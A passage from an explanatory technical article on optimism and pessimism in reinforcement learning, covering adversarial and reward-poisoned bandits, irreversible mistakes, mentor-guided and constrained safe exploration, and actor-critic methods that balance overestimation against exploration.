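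The result supports randomisation as a defence, but it isn't evidence that either agent could recognise a foe. Leike and colleagues trained each agent separately in each room, so neither had to work out which room it was in. They also discarded the worst quarter of the training runs to reduce variance. A harder test would move one agent between unmarked rooms and measure how quickly it changed its strategy.

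### Playing against a real foe

An opponent who knows that the agent uses UCB1 can calculate the agent's next choice, because UCB1 involves no randomness once it has a fixed rule for breaking ties. In the two-armed game, the opponent can always place the reward behind the arm the agent won't choose. UCB1 then never receives a reward and pulls both arms about equally often as their bonuses rise and fall. bayesianbandits' *Adversarial Bandits*, a notebook for a software library, shows the same weakness in rock-paper-scissors, where UCB loses to an opponent that exploits its patterns of play, while a variant of a randomised method called EXP3 withstands such an opponent.

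EXP3, which Auer and colleagues developed for bandits whose payoffs follow no fixed pattern, builds randomness into every choice. One version works with losses, meaning 1 minus the payoff:

1. The agent keeps a running estimate Lᵢ of what each arm i would have lost so far.
2. It pulls arm i with probability pᵢ proportional to exp(−wLᵢ), where w is a learning rate.
3. It divides the loss it observes by pᵢ and adds the result to the estimate for that arm. The other estimates stay the same.

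The division makes up for missing observations. If the agent pulls an arm one time in ten, it counts each of that arm's losses ten times, so the estimates are right on average even though the agent sees only one arm's loss per round.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that, with a suitable w, EXP3's expected regret over T rounds with K arms is at most √(2TK ln K) for any sequence of payoffs between 0 and 1. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 167. One arm must hold the reward in at least half of the rounds, so EXP3 collects on average at least about 4,830 rewards against an adversary that would give UCB1 none.

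This protection gives a weaker guarantee when there is no adversary. Over a million rounds, EXP3's regret bound is about 1,665, whereas UCB1's is about 278 if the arms' averages are fixed and differ by 0.4. Researchers have therefore looked for algorithms, often called best-of-both-worlds algorithms, that do well in both settings without requiring the user to specify which one applies. The algorithm in Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) initially treats the averages as fixed, keeps checking whether the payoffs fit that assumption, and switches permanently to a method like EXP3 if they don't. A later algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin needs no such check. It replaces EXP3's exponential formula with one that lowers a poor arm's probability more slowly, and its regret grows as log T with fixed averages and as √T against an adversary.

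Ortega and Legg note that the best-of-both-worlds algorithms they know of leave out friendly bandits and don't distinguish degrees of friendliness or hostility. The usual measure of regret makes this omission harder to notice. Suppose a strong friend has no default preference between two arms, and the agent chooses between them by flipping a coin. The friend can't predict the choice, so it places the reward on each arm half the time and the agent earns 0.5 per round. Always playing either arm would have earned the same with the rewards where they were, so the agent's regret is zero, even though it could have earned nearly 1 per round by sticking to one arm and letting the friend adapt.

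### When someone alters the payoffs

An opponent may tamper with the payoffs the agent receives without changing the environment. Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, give the examples of making a news site favour certain articles and steering most patients in a trial towards one treatment. They measure the size of such an attack by the total change it makes to the payoffs.

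Against a UCB agent, this cost grows only in proportion to log T. In a two-arm simulation, manipulation made the agent pull the worse arm in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 pulls without it. An ε-greedy agent, which explores at random, pulled the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds with manipulation and in 6 without.

Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, lowers the bound further, proving that an attacker can defeat both UCB and Thompson sampling over T rounds by changing the rewards by a total of about √(log T), and that a much smaller total isn't enough. Lengthening a run from 10,000 rounds to 100 million therefore raises the necessary total by only about 41%. Against ε-greedy, the total must grow at least as fast as log T. Although its exploration is cruder, ε-greedy continues to sample every arm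 at random whatever the payoffs suggest, and those samples keep revealing the arms' true payoffs.

A manipulator can make a good arm look bad with little interference, because the agent soon stops pulling that arm and collects little evidence to the contrary. Jun and colleagues show that making a bad arm look good takes a total change in rewards that grows in proportion to T, since the manipulator has to alter the reward every time the agent pulls the arm. An optimistic agent that can keep trying is thus already fairly well protected against inflated rewards. It is more vulnerable to underrating a good arm, whether because of manipulation or ordinary bad luck.

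### A larger bonus as protection

A larger bonus addresses that weak point. If nobody can change the payoffs by more than C in total, an arm's average after n pulls is off by at most C/n because of manipulation. The agent can add this amount to UCB1's index:

average payoff + √(2 ln t / n) + C/n.

The index of the best arm is then unlikely to fall below the arm's true average, with or without manipulation, so the usual argument for optimism applies again. However, the agent pulls worse arms more often, because C/n takes time to shrink.

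In the earlier example, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the other averages 0.9. If someone replaces the better arm's first 100 rewards with 0, a total change of about 90, UCB1 doesn't try that arm again until about round 400,000. An agent that adds C/n with C = 100 tries it again at about round 270 and soon prefers it. The table gives the approximate regret after 400,000 rounds, measured by the arms' true averages.

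| Method | No manipulation | First 100 payoffs set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 60 | 160,000 |
| UCB1 with C/n added | 210 | 210 |

The more optimistic agent is better protected here. A lower-bound rule would do worst, since it abandons the better arm after one pull even when the payoffs are uncorrupted. So an agent that distrusts its data shouldn't always be pessimistic. If an opponent can hide a good option, an agent that can keep trying should be more optimistic about that option.

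The agent has to know C, or at least a limit on it. In the example, hiding the better arm for 400,000 rounds would cost a manipulator about 360 instead of 90, so the larger bonus raises the price without ruling the manipulation out. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* shows how much harder the problem is without a known limit. The 2020 paper describes arms by d features, and when C is known, its regret bound is the usual one plus a term proportional to C d^(3/2) log T. When C is unknown, its guarantee holds only for C up to

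√T / ( 4d (log log d + 18) log T ).

With five features and a million rounds, this limit is about 0.2, less than changing a single payoff from 1 to 0 would require. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* covers the same threat for agents that use Thompson sampling, with ordinary arms and with arms described by features.

If the manipulator has to commit to its changes before it sees which arm the agent picks, randomisation helps the agent. Zuo credits Lykouris and colleagues with the first algorithms whose regret grows gradually with C in this setting. If the manipulator sees the choice first, it can make any low-regret algorithm suffer regret proportional to T, using changes whose total size grows more slowly than T. Low-regret algorithms are vulnerable because they rarely pull arms they consider bad, so they rarely check whether those arms really are bad.

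Zuo therefore replaces regret with the competitive ratio, which compares the agent's total reward with that of the best arm. Two simple algorithms bring this ratio as close to 1 as the designer likes if the total manipulation grows more slowly than T. They draw on smoothed analysis, which studies how small random perturbations affect an algorithm, and on quantal response, a model of imperfect human choice. Quantal response makes better options more likely but gives every option some probability, as do the tilted strategies of Ortega and Legg's agent.

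A simplified case shows why it helps to keep sampling the arm that looks worse. Suppose two arms average 0.6 and 0.5, and the agent always gives 5% of its pulls to whichever looks worse. Without manipulation, it earns an average of 0.595 per round, or 99.2% of the best possible, although its regret reaches 5,000 over a million rounds. To keep the better arm looking worse throughout, a manipulator would have to take at least 0.1 from each of 50,000 payoffs, also 5,000 in total.

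All of this relies on further pulls. If the manipulated payoffs are in a fixed log, the designer should subtract C/n instead of adding it, because an arm's single logged payoff of 1 may be entirely due to manipulation.

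## Choosing wrongly when mistakes cannot be undone

An agent can correct its optimistic mistakes through further trials only if it survives them. Suppose an agent knows one action that gives a reward of 0.5 per step and has 100 others that it has never tried. Each untried action has a 1% chance of being fatal, which would end all future reward. One of them, unknown to the agent, gives 0.9 per step if it isn't fatal, and the rest give less than 0.5. A single trial reveals an action's reward, and no action gives more than 1 per step.

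An optimist treats every untested action as if it yielded a reward of 1, so it tries all 100, even after finding the one that yields 0.9. It survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so its expected long-run reward is about 0.33 per step, less than if it had never explored. If it stopped when it found the 0.9 action, it would survive with probability 0.63 and earn about 0.56 per step on average. A pessimist allows that any untested action may be fatal, so it stays with the known one and earns 0.5 per step forever.

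The pessimist's error is sometimes the worse one. If each untested action has only a 0.1% chance of being fatal, the optimist survives with probability 0.90 and earns about 0.81 per step on average, while the pessimist earns 0.5. A destroyed agent is easy to notice, but nobody observes the 0.4 per step that the pessimist forgoes, so designers who learn only from visible failures will tend to make their agents too pessimistic.

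### Optimal from here on

UCRL2's regret bound excludes fatal actions by requiring a finite diameter, so that the agent can always get back to where it was. Without that requirement, theorists have to settle for a weaker guarantee. Sunehag and Hutter prove one for an optimistic agent that has a finite list of deterministic environments, one of which is the true one:

1. The agent picks the environment and policy that together promise the highest value.
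2. It follows that policy until an observation contradicts the chosen environment.
3. It removes every contradicted environment from the list and picks again.

Since the list is finite, the contradictions eventually stop. From then on, the agent receives exactly the reward it expected from its chosen environment. The true environment is still on the list, so the best reward achievable in it can't be higher. The agent therefore acts optimally from that point, even if it never identifies the true environment.

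Before that point, the agent can fall short of the best achievable value by more than ε only in the last steps before a contradiction, because discounting makes anything later too small to matter. With N environments and a discount factor γ, the number of such steps is at most

(N − 1) × ln( 1 / (ε(1 − γ)) ) / (1 − γ).

For ten environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 414 steps. It grows quickly with the number of features. Ten unknown yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible environments, which raises the bound to about 47,000 steps. Sunehag and Hutter reduce it by letting the agent discard "laws", each of which predicts part of an observation, instead of whole environments. Twenty laws describe the ten features, and only ten of those laws are false, so the bound falls to about 460 steps.

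However, the agent's performance is optimal only given what has already happened. An agent still meets this standard if the third of the hundred actions kills it, because every policy is then worth the same. Sunehag and Hutter say that an agent could achieve optimality by self-destructing, and that aiming only for the best bound of this kind can be a very bad idea. They also describe a choice between two actions, one leading to the highest reward forever and the other to the lowest. No agent can guarantee a good outcome in this case, because nothing shows which action is which.

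They suggest applying the two attitudes in order. The agent first rules out every action that would lead to disaster in some environment on its list, then chooses optimistically among the rest. In the choice between heaven and hell, this first step rules out both actions, so the agent has to reconsider them. With the hundred untested actions, it rules out all of them, and the agent behaves like the pessimist. The agent can explore only if it can learn that an action is safe without trying it, from its experience with similar actions or from somebody else.

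### The danger of never missing anything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the weaker guarantee can itself be dangerous if an agent has to meet it everywhere. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its value approaches the best achievable from its current position. Such an agent may make any number of mistakes on the way.

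Their theorem assumes that the true environment never offers close to the maximum reward forever. Under this "No Heaven" assumption, every conceivable event, including the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible.

The proof depends on environments that the agent can never rule out. Suppose it abandons a course of action after 1,000 attempts. In another computable environment, which has behaved identically so far, attempt 1,001 leads to maximum reward forever. An agent that never makes that attempt has the same experiences in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both and remains far from optimal in the second. An agent that is eventually optimal in every computable environment must therefore keep returning to every course of action. If one of these has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 0.7% chance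 of surviving 500 attempts, and its chance of survival tends to zero as the attempts continue.

One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing something.

An event is "inaccessible" if, after some point, the agent has no recurring, recognisable opportunity to bring it about. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world nearly always has the means to do so. They accept that destruction could become inaccessible without a real loss of capacity. A chess program can't destroy itself but is no less capable for that, and an agent that had filled in the only pit in its world would also count as incapacitated.

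The theorem also does not specify how soon the destruction comes, and it applies only to agents that refuse to exclude any computable environment in advance. An agent can escape it by accepting that it may miss something, as a Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward does. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of one half that this time never comes, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action at the very start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring and won't find out if the action starts giving rewards at step 1,000.

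### A mentor who takes the risks

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's next actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because it has only a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over tends to zero. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor.

Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid. Reward dispensers gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 each time, and traps gave −30 on every step after the agent entered one. Each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap, so an agent entering ten unknown cells had about an 11% chance of avoiding them all. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into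 traps. Mentee gave control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

This was a favourable test, because the mentor could never make a fatal mistake. Mentee's own choices also have no safety guarantee. When Mentee isn't exploring, it maximises expected reward under its beliefs, and it may enter a trap it has misjudged.

Cohen and Hutter replace that expected reward with the worst case over the agent's most probable models. To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates what the mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if no policy gives it a worst-case value above zero.

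Their theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, a doomsday model can match the true environment until E happens and then give zero reward forever. Until E happens, the data fit both models equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If the agent's set of most probable models must cover a large enough share of its belief, the set will always include the doomsday model. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

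The probability that the agent itself is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − s) / w,

where s is the share of belief that those models have to cover and w is the doomsday model's initial probability. If w is one in a million, s = 0.95 gives a limit of 50,000, which says nothing. To bring the limit down to 1%, s has to be 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent could begin by watching the mentor for a long time, which would concentrate its beliefs on the true environment. The doomsday model would gain by the same factor, and if w rose to one in a thousand, an s of 99.999% would be enough.

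The theorem covers events that the designers never thought of, whether good or bad. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid being the first to cause a new kind of accident may also leave the first cure for a disease to its mentor.

The agent can still do better than its mentor. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5. In the long run, the agent will choose the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is, because neither action is new. Cohen and Hutter expect a very pessimistic agent to outperform people on many tasks by using patterns that people have overlooked, but their argument for this is informal. They also cite an experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

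Several things remain open:

- Computation: the agent is intractable unless its class of models is very simple.
- The true model: the proofs assume that the agent's lists include the true environment and the mentor's actual policy.
- The mentor: the theorem lets the mentor cause E, and once that has happened the agent has a precedent and may do it again.
- Time: the results about performance and questions hold in the limit, with no bound on how many questions the agent asks first.

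An agent may be safer following a mentor's example than relying on the mentor to supervise it. A person might never carry out some complicated, dangerous sequence of actions, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent begins it.

### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about safety

If the agent can measure safety separately from reward, it can be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety. Suppose it is choosing between three settings of a machine, and the safety margin must not fall below zero. The table gives confidence intervals.

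| Setting | Reward | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| B | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| C | 0.60 to 1.00 | −0.2 to 0.6 |

An agent that is optimistic about both safety and reward tries C, which might be unsafe. If it is pessimistic about both, it picks A and learns little. If it is pessimistic about safety but optimistic about reward, it rules out C and then tries B, the remaining setting with the highest possible reward.

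SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, develops this idea into a method for tuning machines while they run. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) sets out its steps for a task where lower values are better. If higher values are better, they are:

1. Start from at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a confidence interval for every setting, to the measurements so far.
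3. Put a setting in the safe set if its lower bound meets the safety requirement.
4. Within the safe set, mark the potential maximisers, whose upper bound on performance is at least as high as the best lower bound.
5. Also mark the expanders, where a measurement as good as the upper bound would add new settings to the safe set.
6. Measure the marked setting with the widest interval, and return to step 2.

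The agent is pessimistic in step 3, where a mistake could be irreversible, and optimistic in steps 4 and 5, where a mistake wastes one measurement of a setting already judged safe.

The original method also needs a limit on how quickly safety can change from one setting to the next. Suppose a drone's controller has one adjustable number, x, and a true safety margin of 0.5 − 0.5x. The agent doesn't know this formula, but it knows that x = 0 is safe and that the margin changes by at most 1 per unit of x. It measures the margin at 0 until the half-width of its confidence interval is 0.1. If its estimate is the correct value, 0.5, the lower bound is 0.4, so every setting from 0 to 0.4 must be safe. Measuring at 0.4 in the same way gives a lower bound of 0.2 and extends the safe set to 0.6. Further measurements extend it to 0.7 and then 0.75, in ever smaller steps.

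This caution can fail if the assumed limit is too low. If the agent assumed that the margin changes by at most 0.3 per unit, it would treat every setting up to 1.33 as safe after its first measurement, although the true margin at 1.33 is −0.17. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses a version that doesn't need the limit and predicts the safety of new settings from the Gaussian process alone. It finds expanders with an optimistic test of whether a new measurement could enlarge the safe set. The most uncertain safe settings are usually on the edge of the set, so the drone tends to explore where it can learn most about the settings outside it.

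### A safe set that stops growing

In the drone example, the safe set never gets past x = 0.8, although every setting up to 1 is safe. The true margin at 0.8 is 0.1, but the agent can only measure it to within 0.1, so the lower bound is zero and the agent can't justify another step. Measuring to within 0.01 would move the limit to 0.98.

More precise measurements can't help the agent cross an unsafe gap. Suppose the margin is negative just above x = 1 but positive again from 1.5, and the drone flies best at x = 2. SafeOpt will never find that setting, because it can extend the safe set only through safe settings.

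An agent stuck below x = 1 still succeeds by the standard of the usual guarantees, which cover only the settings it can safely reach from its starting point. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which extends SafeOpt to several safety requirements, proves that the safe set must grow within a limited number of measurements if it can grow from the starting point at a given accuracy. This is because, while the set stays the same, the marked settings can only become fewer, and each measurement reduces the uncertainty about them. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the largest reachable safe set by repeating the expansion step forever, and calls the best setting inside it the natural objective.

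*GoSafe* (2021) presents a method for robots that tries settings outside the current safe set as well as inside it, and may stop the outside trials early. But its guarantee covers only the best setting in the safely reachable set, which may not be the best overall.

When a safe set stops growing, the agent may have reached a real boundary, its measurements may be too imprecise, or there may be a gap with better settings beyond it. A designer can check for imprecision by measuring more accurately at the edge and seeing whether growth resumes. To look for a gap, the designer needs information from elsewhere, such as another setting known to be safe. Some methods make the halt easier to see. The survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) describes an algorithm called StageOpt that expands the safe set first and only then looks for the best setting.

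When actions change the agent's state, the agent can get stuck in a state that is itself safe. A rover, for example, may be safe at the bottom of a crater but unable to leave. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore requires that the agent can reach each new state safely and get back again. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends this to environments where actions have random outcomes. It keeps a pessimistic and an optimistic set of safe states and uses both to decide where to sample next. A state qualifies for either set only if the agent can return from it to the current pessimistic set. The agent can therefore explore optimistically while relying on the pessimistic set for its return.

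### Constraints on a whole episode

Designers can also set a safety requirement for a whole sequence of actions. A constrained Markov decision process has a second total alongside the reward, such as the time a robot spends in safe positions, and the agent must keep the expected value of this second total at or above a limit b. An agent that is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety would choose the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic safety estimate is at least b.

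Ganguly and colleagues instead have their agent use the most favourable plausible dynamics for both reward and safety, and add an explicit adversary as the source of pessimism.

The usual way to handle such a requirement is to add a multiple of the safety total to the reward and solve a single problem. That fails here because the adversary that lowers the reward most may not be the one that lowers safety most. Ganguly and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for any shortfall,

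reward − λ max(0, b − safety),

so that a policy earns nothing extra for being safer than required.

Both the regret and the total violation provably grow more slowly than the number of episodes T. The total violation adds up the shortfalls and ignores any surplus, so an agent can't make up for a dangerous episode with an unusually safe one. The regret bound depends on λ, which can grow with T, so regret may grow somewhat faster than the √T in the formula.

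Violations can continue even when their total grows slowly. If the total grew exactly as √T, it would rise from 100 after 10,000 episodes to 1,000 after a million, even as the average per episode fell from 0.01 to 0.001. That may be tolerable if a violation means an overheated motor, but not if it means a crash. Ganguly and colleagues leave reducing the violations to zero for future work.

They compared the method with a version that has no safety requirement, on two simulated tasks where an adversary disturbed the motion. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the cost is the cart's distance from the centre. The constrained agent approached a reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and stayed below the cost limit of 30. The unconstrained agent earned slightly less and stayed above the limit from about episode 1,000 on. In Pendulum, where the agent holds a pendulum upright,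 the unconstrained agent earned more but remained unsafe throughout the evaluation, while the constrained agent stayed within its limit.

These results show that the penalty works, but the comparison is easy because the other agent had no incentive to be safe. The experimenters chose the penalty weights, 30 for CartPole and 50 for Pendulum, and finding a good value may itself take unsafe trials. The simulator also returned to the same starting state after every episode, so none of the violations was irreversible. An agent that is optimistic about safety would try the hundred untested actions, just as the ordinary optimist does.

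### Asking before acting

Cohen and colleagues list several rules researchers have tried for when an agent should ask for help, such as asking when the agent knows no similar state or when a very low reward is likely. They also describe an agent by Kosoy that takes an action in a state only if it has seen a mentor take it there. Its total regret is finite if the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action. But the method requires a finite number of states, and in a complex environment the agent may never see the same state twice.

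Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how few questions an agent can ask and still avoid catastrophe. In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs instead of their sum. Small risks compound in the product. An agent that is 99.9% safe in every round survives 1,000 rounds with probability 0.37, and 10,000 rounds with probability 0.00005.

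"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, an agent must either constantly ask a mentor for help or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This is plausible if the right action in a new situation has no connection with earlier ones, because the mentor's past answers then don't help the agent choose. If the mentor's behaviour instead follows a pattern that an ordinary online learner could pick up, the paper gives an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

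In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, where actions can have permanent consequences. The agent applies what it learns from the mentor in one state to similar states, and both its regret and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than the number of time steps. If the questions grew as the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask about 1,000 times in a million steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that their result may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets.

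Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also relies on its mentor less and less, but with no bound on how long this takes. The faster guarantee depends on stronger assumptions about how knowledge carries over from one state to another. If two states look alike but the mentor's action is safe in only one of them, the agent may not ask the mentor for help in the other.

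## Mixing the two assumptions or switching between them

SafeOpt can be pessimistic about safety and optimistic about reward because it measures the two separately. An agent that estimates only one quantity can still combine the two attitudes by giving weight to both the best and the worst case, or by changing its attitude as it learns.

### Between the best case and the worst

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by

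w × (best case) + (1 − w) × (worst case),

where w, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how optimistic the decision maker is. At w = 0 this is the maximin rule, and at w = 1 it is pure optimism. If the two cases are the ends of a confidence interval, the score equals the average payoff plus (2w − 1) times the half-width. A w below ½ therefore acts as a penalty, like a negative η, and a w above ½ acts as a bonus. In the three-arm example, the agent picks the first arm when w is below about 0.36, the third when w is above about 0.69, and the second in between.

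Hurwicz's rule scores an option using only its best and worst values across the plausible models. Suppose one option yields 1 in 99 of 100 plausible models and 0 in the remaining one, while another yields 1 in a single model and 0 in the other 99. Both options score w, the weight on the best case. An agent that considers the models equally likely and averages over them values the options at 0.99 and 0.01.

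### Averaging and random draws

An agent that averages over models can explore without a bonus if it plans for what it will learn. Suppose one arm always gives 0.55. Another gives 1 or 0, and the agent's prior treats every average between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With one round left, the agent picks the known arm, because the other's expected reward is only 0.50. With two rounds left, it tries the unknown arm first. If the arm gives 1, the agent's estimate of its average rises to 0.67 and it pulls the arm again. If the arm gives 0, the agent switches to the known one. This plan has an expected total of 0.50 + ½ × (0.67 + 0.55), or about 1.11, compared with 1.10 from pulling the known arm twice.

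Bayesian planning treats the agent's beliefs as part of the state. It quickly requires too much computation. Ten rounds with ten arms, each with two possible payoffs, allow about 10 trillion sequences of pulls and payoffs, although many of them lead to the same beliefs.

Thompson sampling, which Ortega and colleagues used to infer a bandit's attitude, avoids the planning. The agent draws a random value for each arm from its beliefs about that arm's average payoff, then pulls the arm with the highest draw. It therefore pulls each arm with the same probability that it assigns to that arm being the best. In the three-arm example, if every payoff is 0 or 1 and the agent initially considers all average payoffs equally likely, it pulls the arms about 20%, 57% and 23% of the time.

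The draws contain no bonus, since each arm's draws average to the agent's estimate for that arm. But the agent acts on the highest draw, which tends to be too high for the same reason that the highest estimate in a log does. When the agent learns online, this leads it to try arms it knows little about, and the new payoffs correct its beliefs.

In an MDP, the agent draws a whole model and follows the best plan for that model for some time before drawing again. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be ten steps to the left or ten steps to the right. An agent that draws once walks to one end and learns where the prize is. If it drew a new model at every step, its first ten steps would all go the same way only about once in 500 attempts.

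Thompson sampling explores enough only if the prior is wide enough. In the earlier example of an unlucky start, one arm always gives 0.5 and the other averages 0.9 but gives 0 on its first pull. After that pull, an agent whose prior treated every average as equally likely has a 25% chance in each round of trying the better arm again. If its prior was instead equivalent to having seen 200 pulls of that arm averaging 0.30, the chance is about 3 in a billion, so it behaves like the pessimist, who never tries that arm again. The prior must also include the true model, as it must for a reactive bandit.

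With neural networks, an agent can imitate the draw by picking one member of an ensemble at random for each episode. This fails if the members make similar predictions about places the agent has never visited, a problem Diaz-Bone and colleagues found with the usual random networks.

### Two critics and a conflict

Actor-critic methods train critic networks to estimate the value of actions and actor networks to choose actions with high estimated values. Each training target for the critic includes the critic's own estimate for the next state, so an overestimate in one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

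Two widely used methods, TD3 and SAC, limit overestimation by training two critics and using the lower estimate. Suppose ten actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of ten single estimates is about 1.54 too high on average. If the agent first takes the lower of two estimates for each action, the highest of those ten lower estimates is about 0.67 too high on average.

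The same rule discourages exploration. An action that the critics rate at 10 and 14 scores 10, so the agent prefers an action that both rate at 11, even though the first action's average is 12. The agent then collects no data that could settle the critics' disagreement. *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) points out that some leading algorithms corrected the overestimation while others used it to explore.

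Both optimism and pessimism are reasonable for an agent that learns online and offline at once. Every action brings new data, which favours optimism. Between actions, the agent trains on a buffer of stored experience, where picking the highest estimate causes the same problem as in a fixed log.

### A bandit that picks the attitude

Moskovitz and colleagues adjust how optimistic or pessimistic the agent is during training. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm similar to EXP3 picks one of two weights for the critics' disagreement. The agent trains its critics and actor with that weight, and the bandit becomes more likely to pick it again if the episode's reward was higher than the previous one's.

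The "optimistic" setting uses the plain average of the two critics, with no bonus added. It counts as optimistic because maximisation tends to make that average too high. The pessimistic setting turns estimates of 10 and 14 into about 9.2, which is lower than either. In Hurwicz's terms, the agent switches between w = 0.5 and a w of about −0.2.

When the attitude was fixed, the optimistic setting did better on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and the pessimistic setting did better on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The bandit version matched the better setting on each. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it became more pessimistic for about half of training and then more optimistic.

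The method also changed the critics, which learned the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. The table gives rewards after a million steps, averaged over ten runs. The middle column shows the effect of the new critics without the bandit.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 with the new critics | New critics and bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 11,170 | 13,144 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,392 | 3,688 |
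| Ant | 4,242 | 5,642 | 6,336 |
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,003 | 5,899 |

On Ant, the new critics alone account for about two thirds of the improvement over TD3, but on Hopper and Humanoid the improvement appears only with the bandit.

### Two actors with different attitudes

*Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic* (Nauman and Cygan, 2025) uses optimism and pessimism at once, instead of alternating between them, by training an optimistic actor and a pessimistic one. The optimistic actor chooses the agent's actions during training and receives a bonus for disagreement between the critics. The pessimistic actor supplies the actions for the critics' training targets and is the policy used for evaluation.

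A KL penalty keeps the two actors close, because if they differed too much, the stored data would no longer cover the actions the pessimistic actor takes. The method adjusts both the penalty and the bonus during training to hold the divergence near a target.

Nauman and Cygan tested the method on 30 simulated movement and manipulation tasks, with ten runs of a million steps each. They compared it with TD3, SAC, Tactical Optimism and Pessimism, and two other methods that adjust optimism or pessimism. The method reached the best competitor's final performance in 60% as many steps, and took about 15% more computing time than SAC.

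They also tested the method with parts removed on 15 of the tasks. When the optimistic actor also handled the training targets, the score fell to 8% of the full method's with two training updates per step, and to 17% with sixteen. Without the KL penalty, which keeps the two actors close together, it fell to 42% with two updates and 77% with sixteen. So the bonus helped only when a separate pessimistic actor handled the training targets and the two actors stayed close.

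Nauman and Cygan interpret the lower-of-two rule as maximising an exponential utility, which corresponds to the effective value with a negative η. The match is loose, because the lower of two estimates is their average minus one standard deviation, whereas the effective value of a Gaussian subtracts a multiple of the variance. The rule corresponds more closely to a foe with a fixed limit, ρ = ½.

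Kobayashi (2024), in *DROP*, combines several attitudes in one ensemble. The idea comes from dopamine neurons, some of which respond more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones. If δ is the difference between what a critic expected and what it observed, an optimistic critic learns from

(exp(ηδ) − 1) / η

instead of δ. At η = 1, a good surprise of 1 counts as 1.72 and a bad one as −0.63. A negative η reverses the imbalance. Such a critic stops changing on average when its estimate equals the effective value of what it observes. The actor follows the median of the critics' signals. Since these surprises include ordinary randomness that more data cannot remove, the critics differ partly in their attitude to risk and not only in their attitude to the unknown.

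### From a log to a live task

Many projects train a policy on logged data and then fine-tune it with a limited amount of new experience. Pessimism, as in pessimistic value iteration, protects the agent in the first phase, but the resulting policy avoids unfamiliar actions in the second, when the agent could try them and learn from the results.

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two attitudes at this point. From each of four logs, the researchers trained policies that put different weights on predicted reward and on avoiding uncertainty. They then fine-tuned one optimistic and one pessimistic policy for 100,000 steps each, either on the task that had produced the log or on a changed version with stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and different rewards. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and an expert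 scores 100. The random logs come from an untrained policy, and the replay logs contain everything a partly trained policy had experienced.

| Log | Same task, optimist | Same task, pessimist | Changed task, optimist | Changed task, pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 48.4 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 12.8 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 56.2 | 85.9 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
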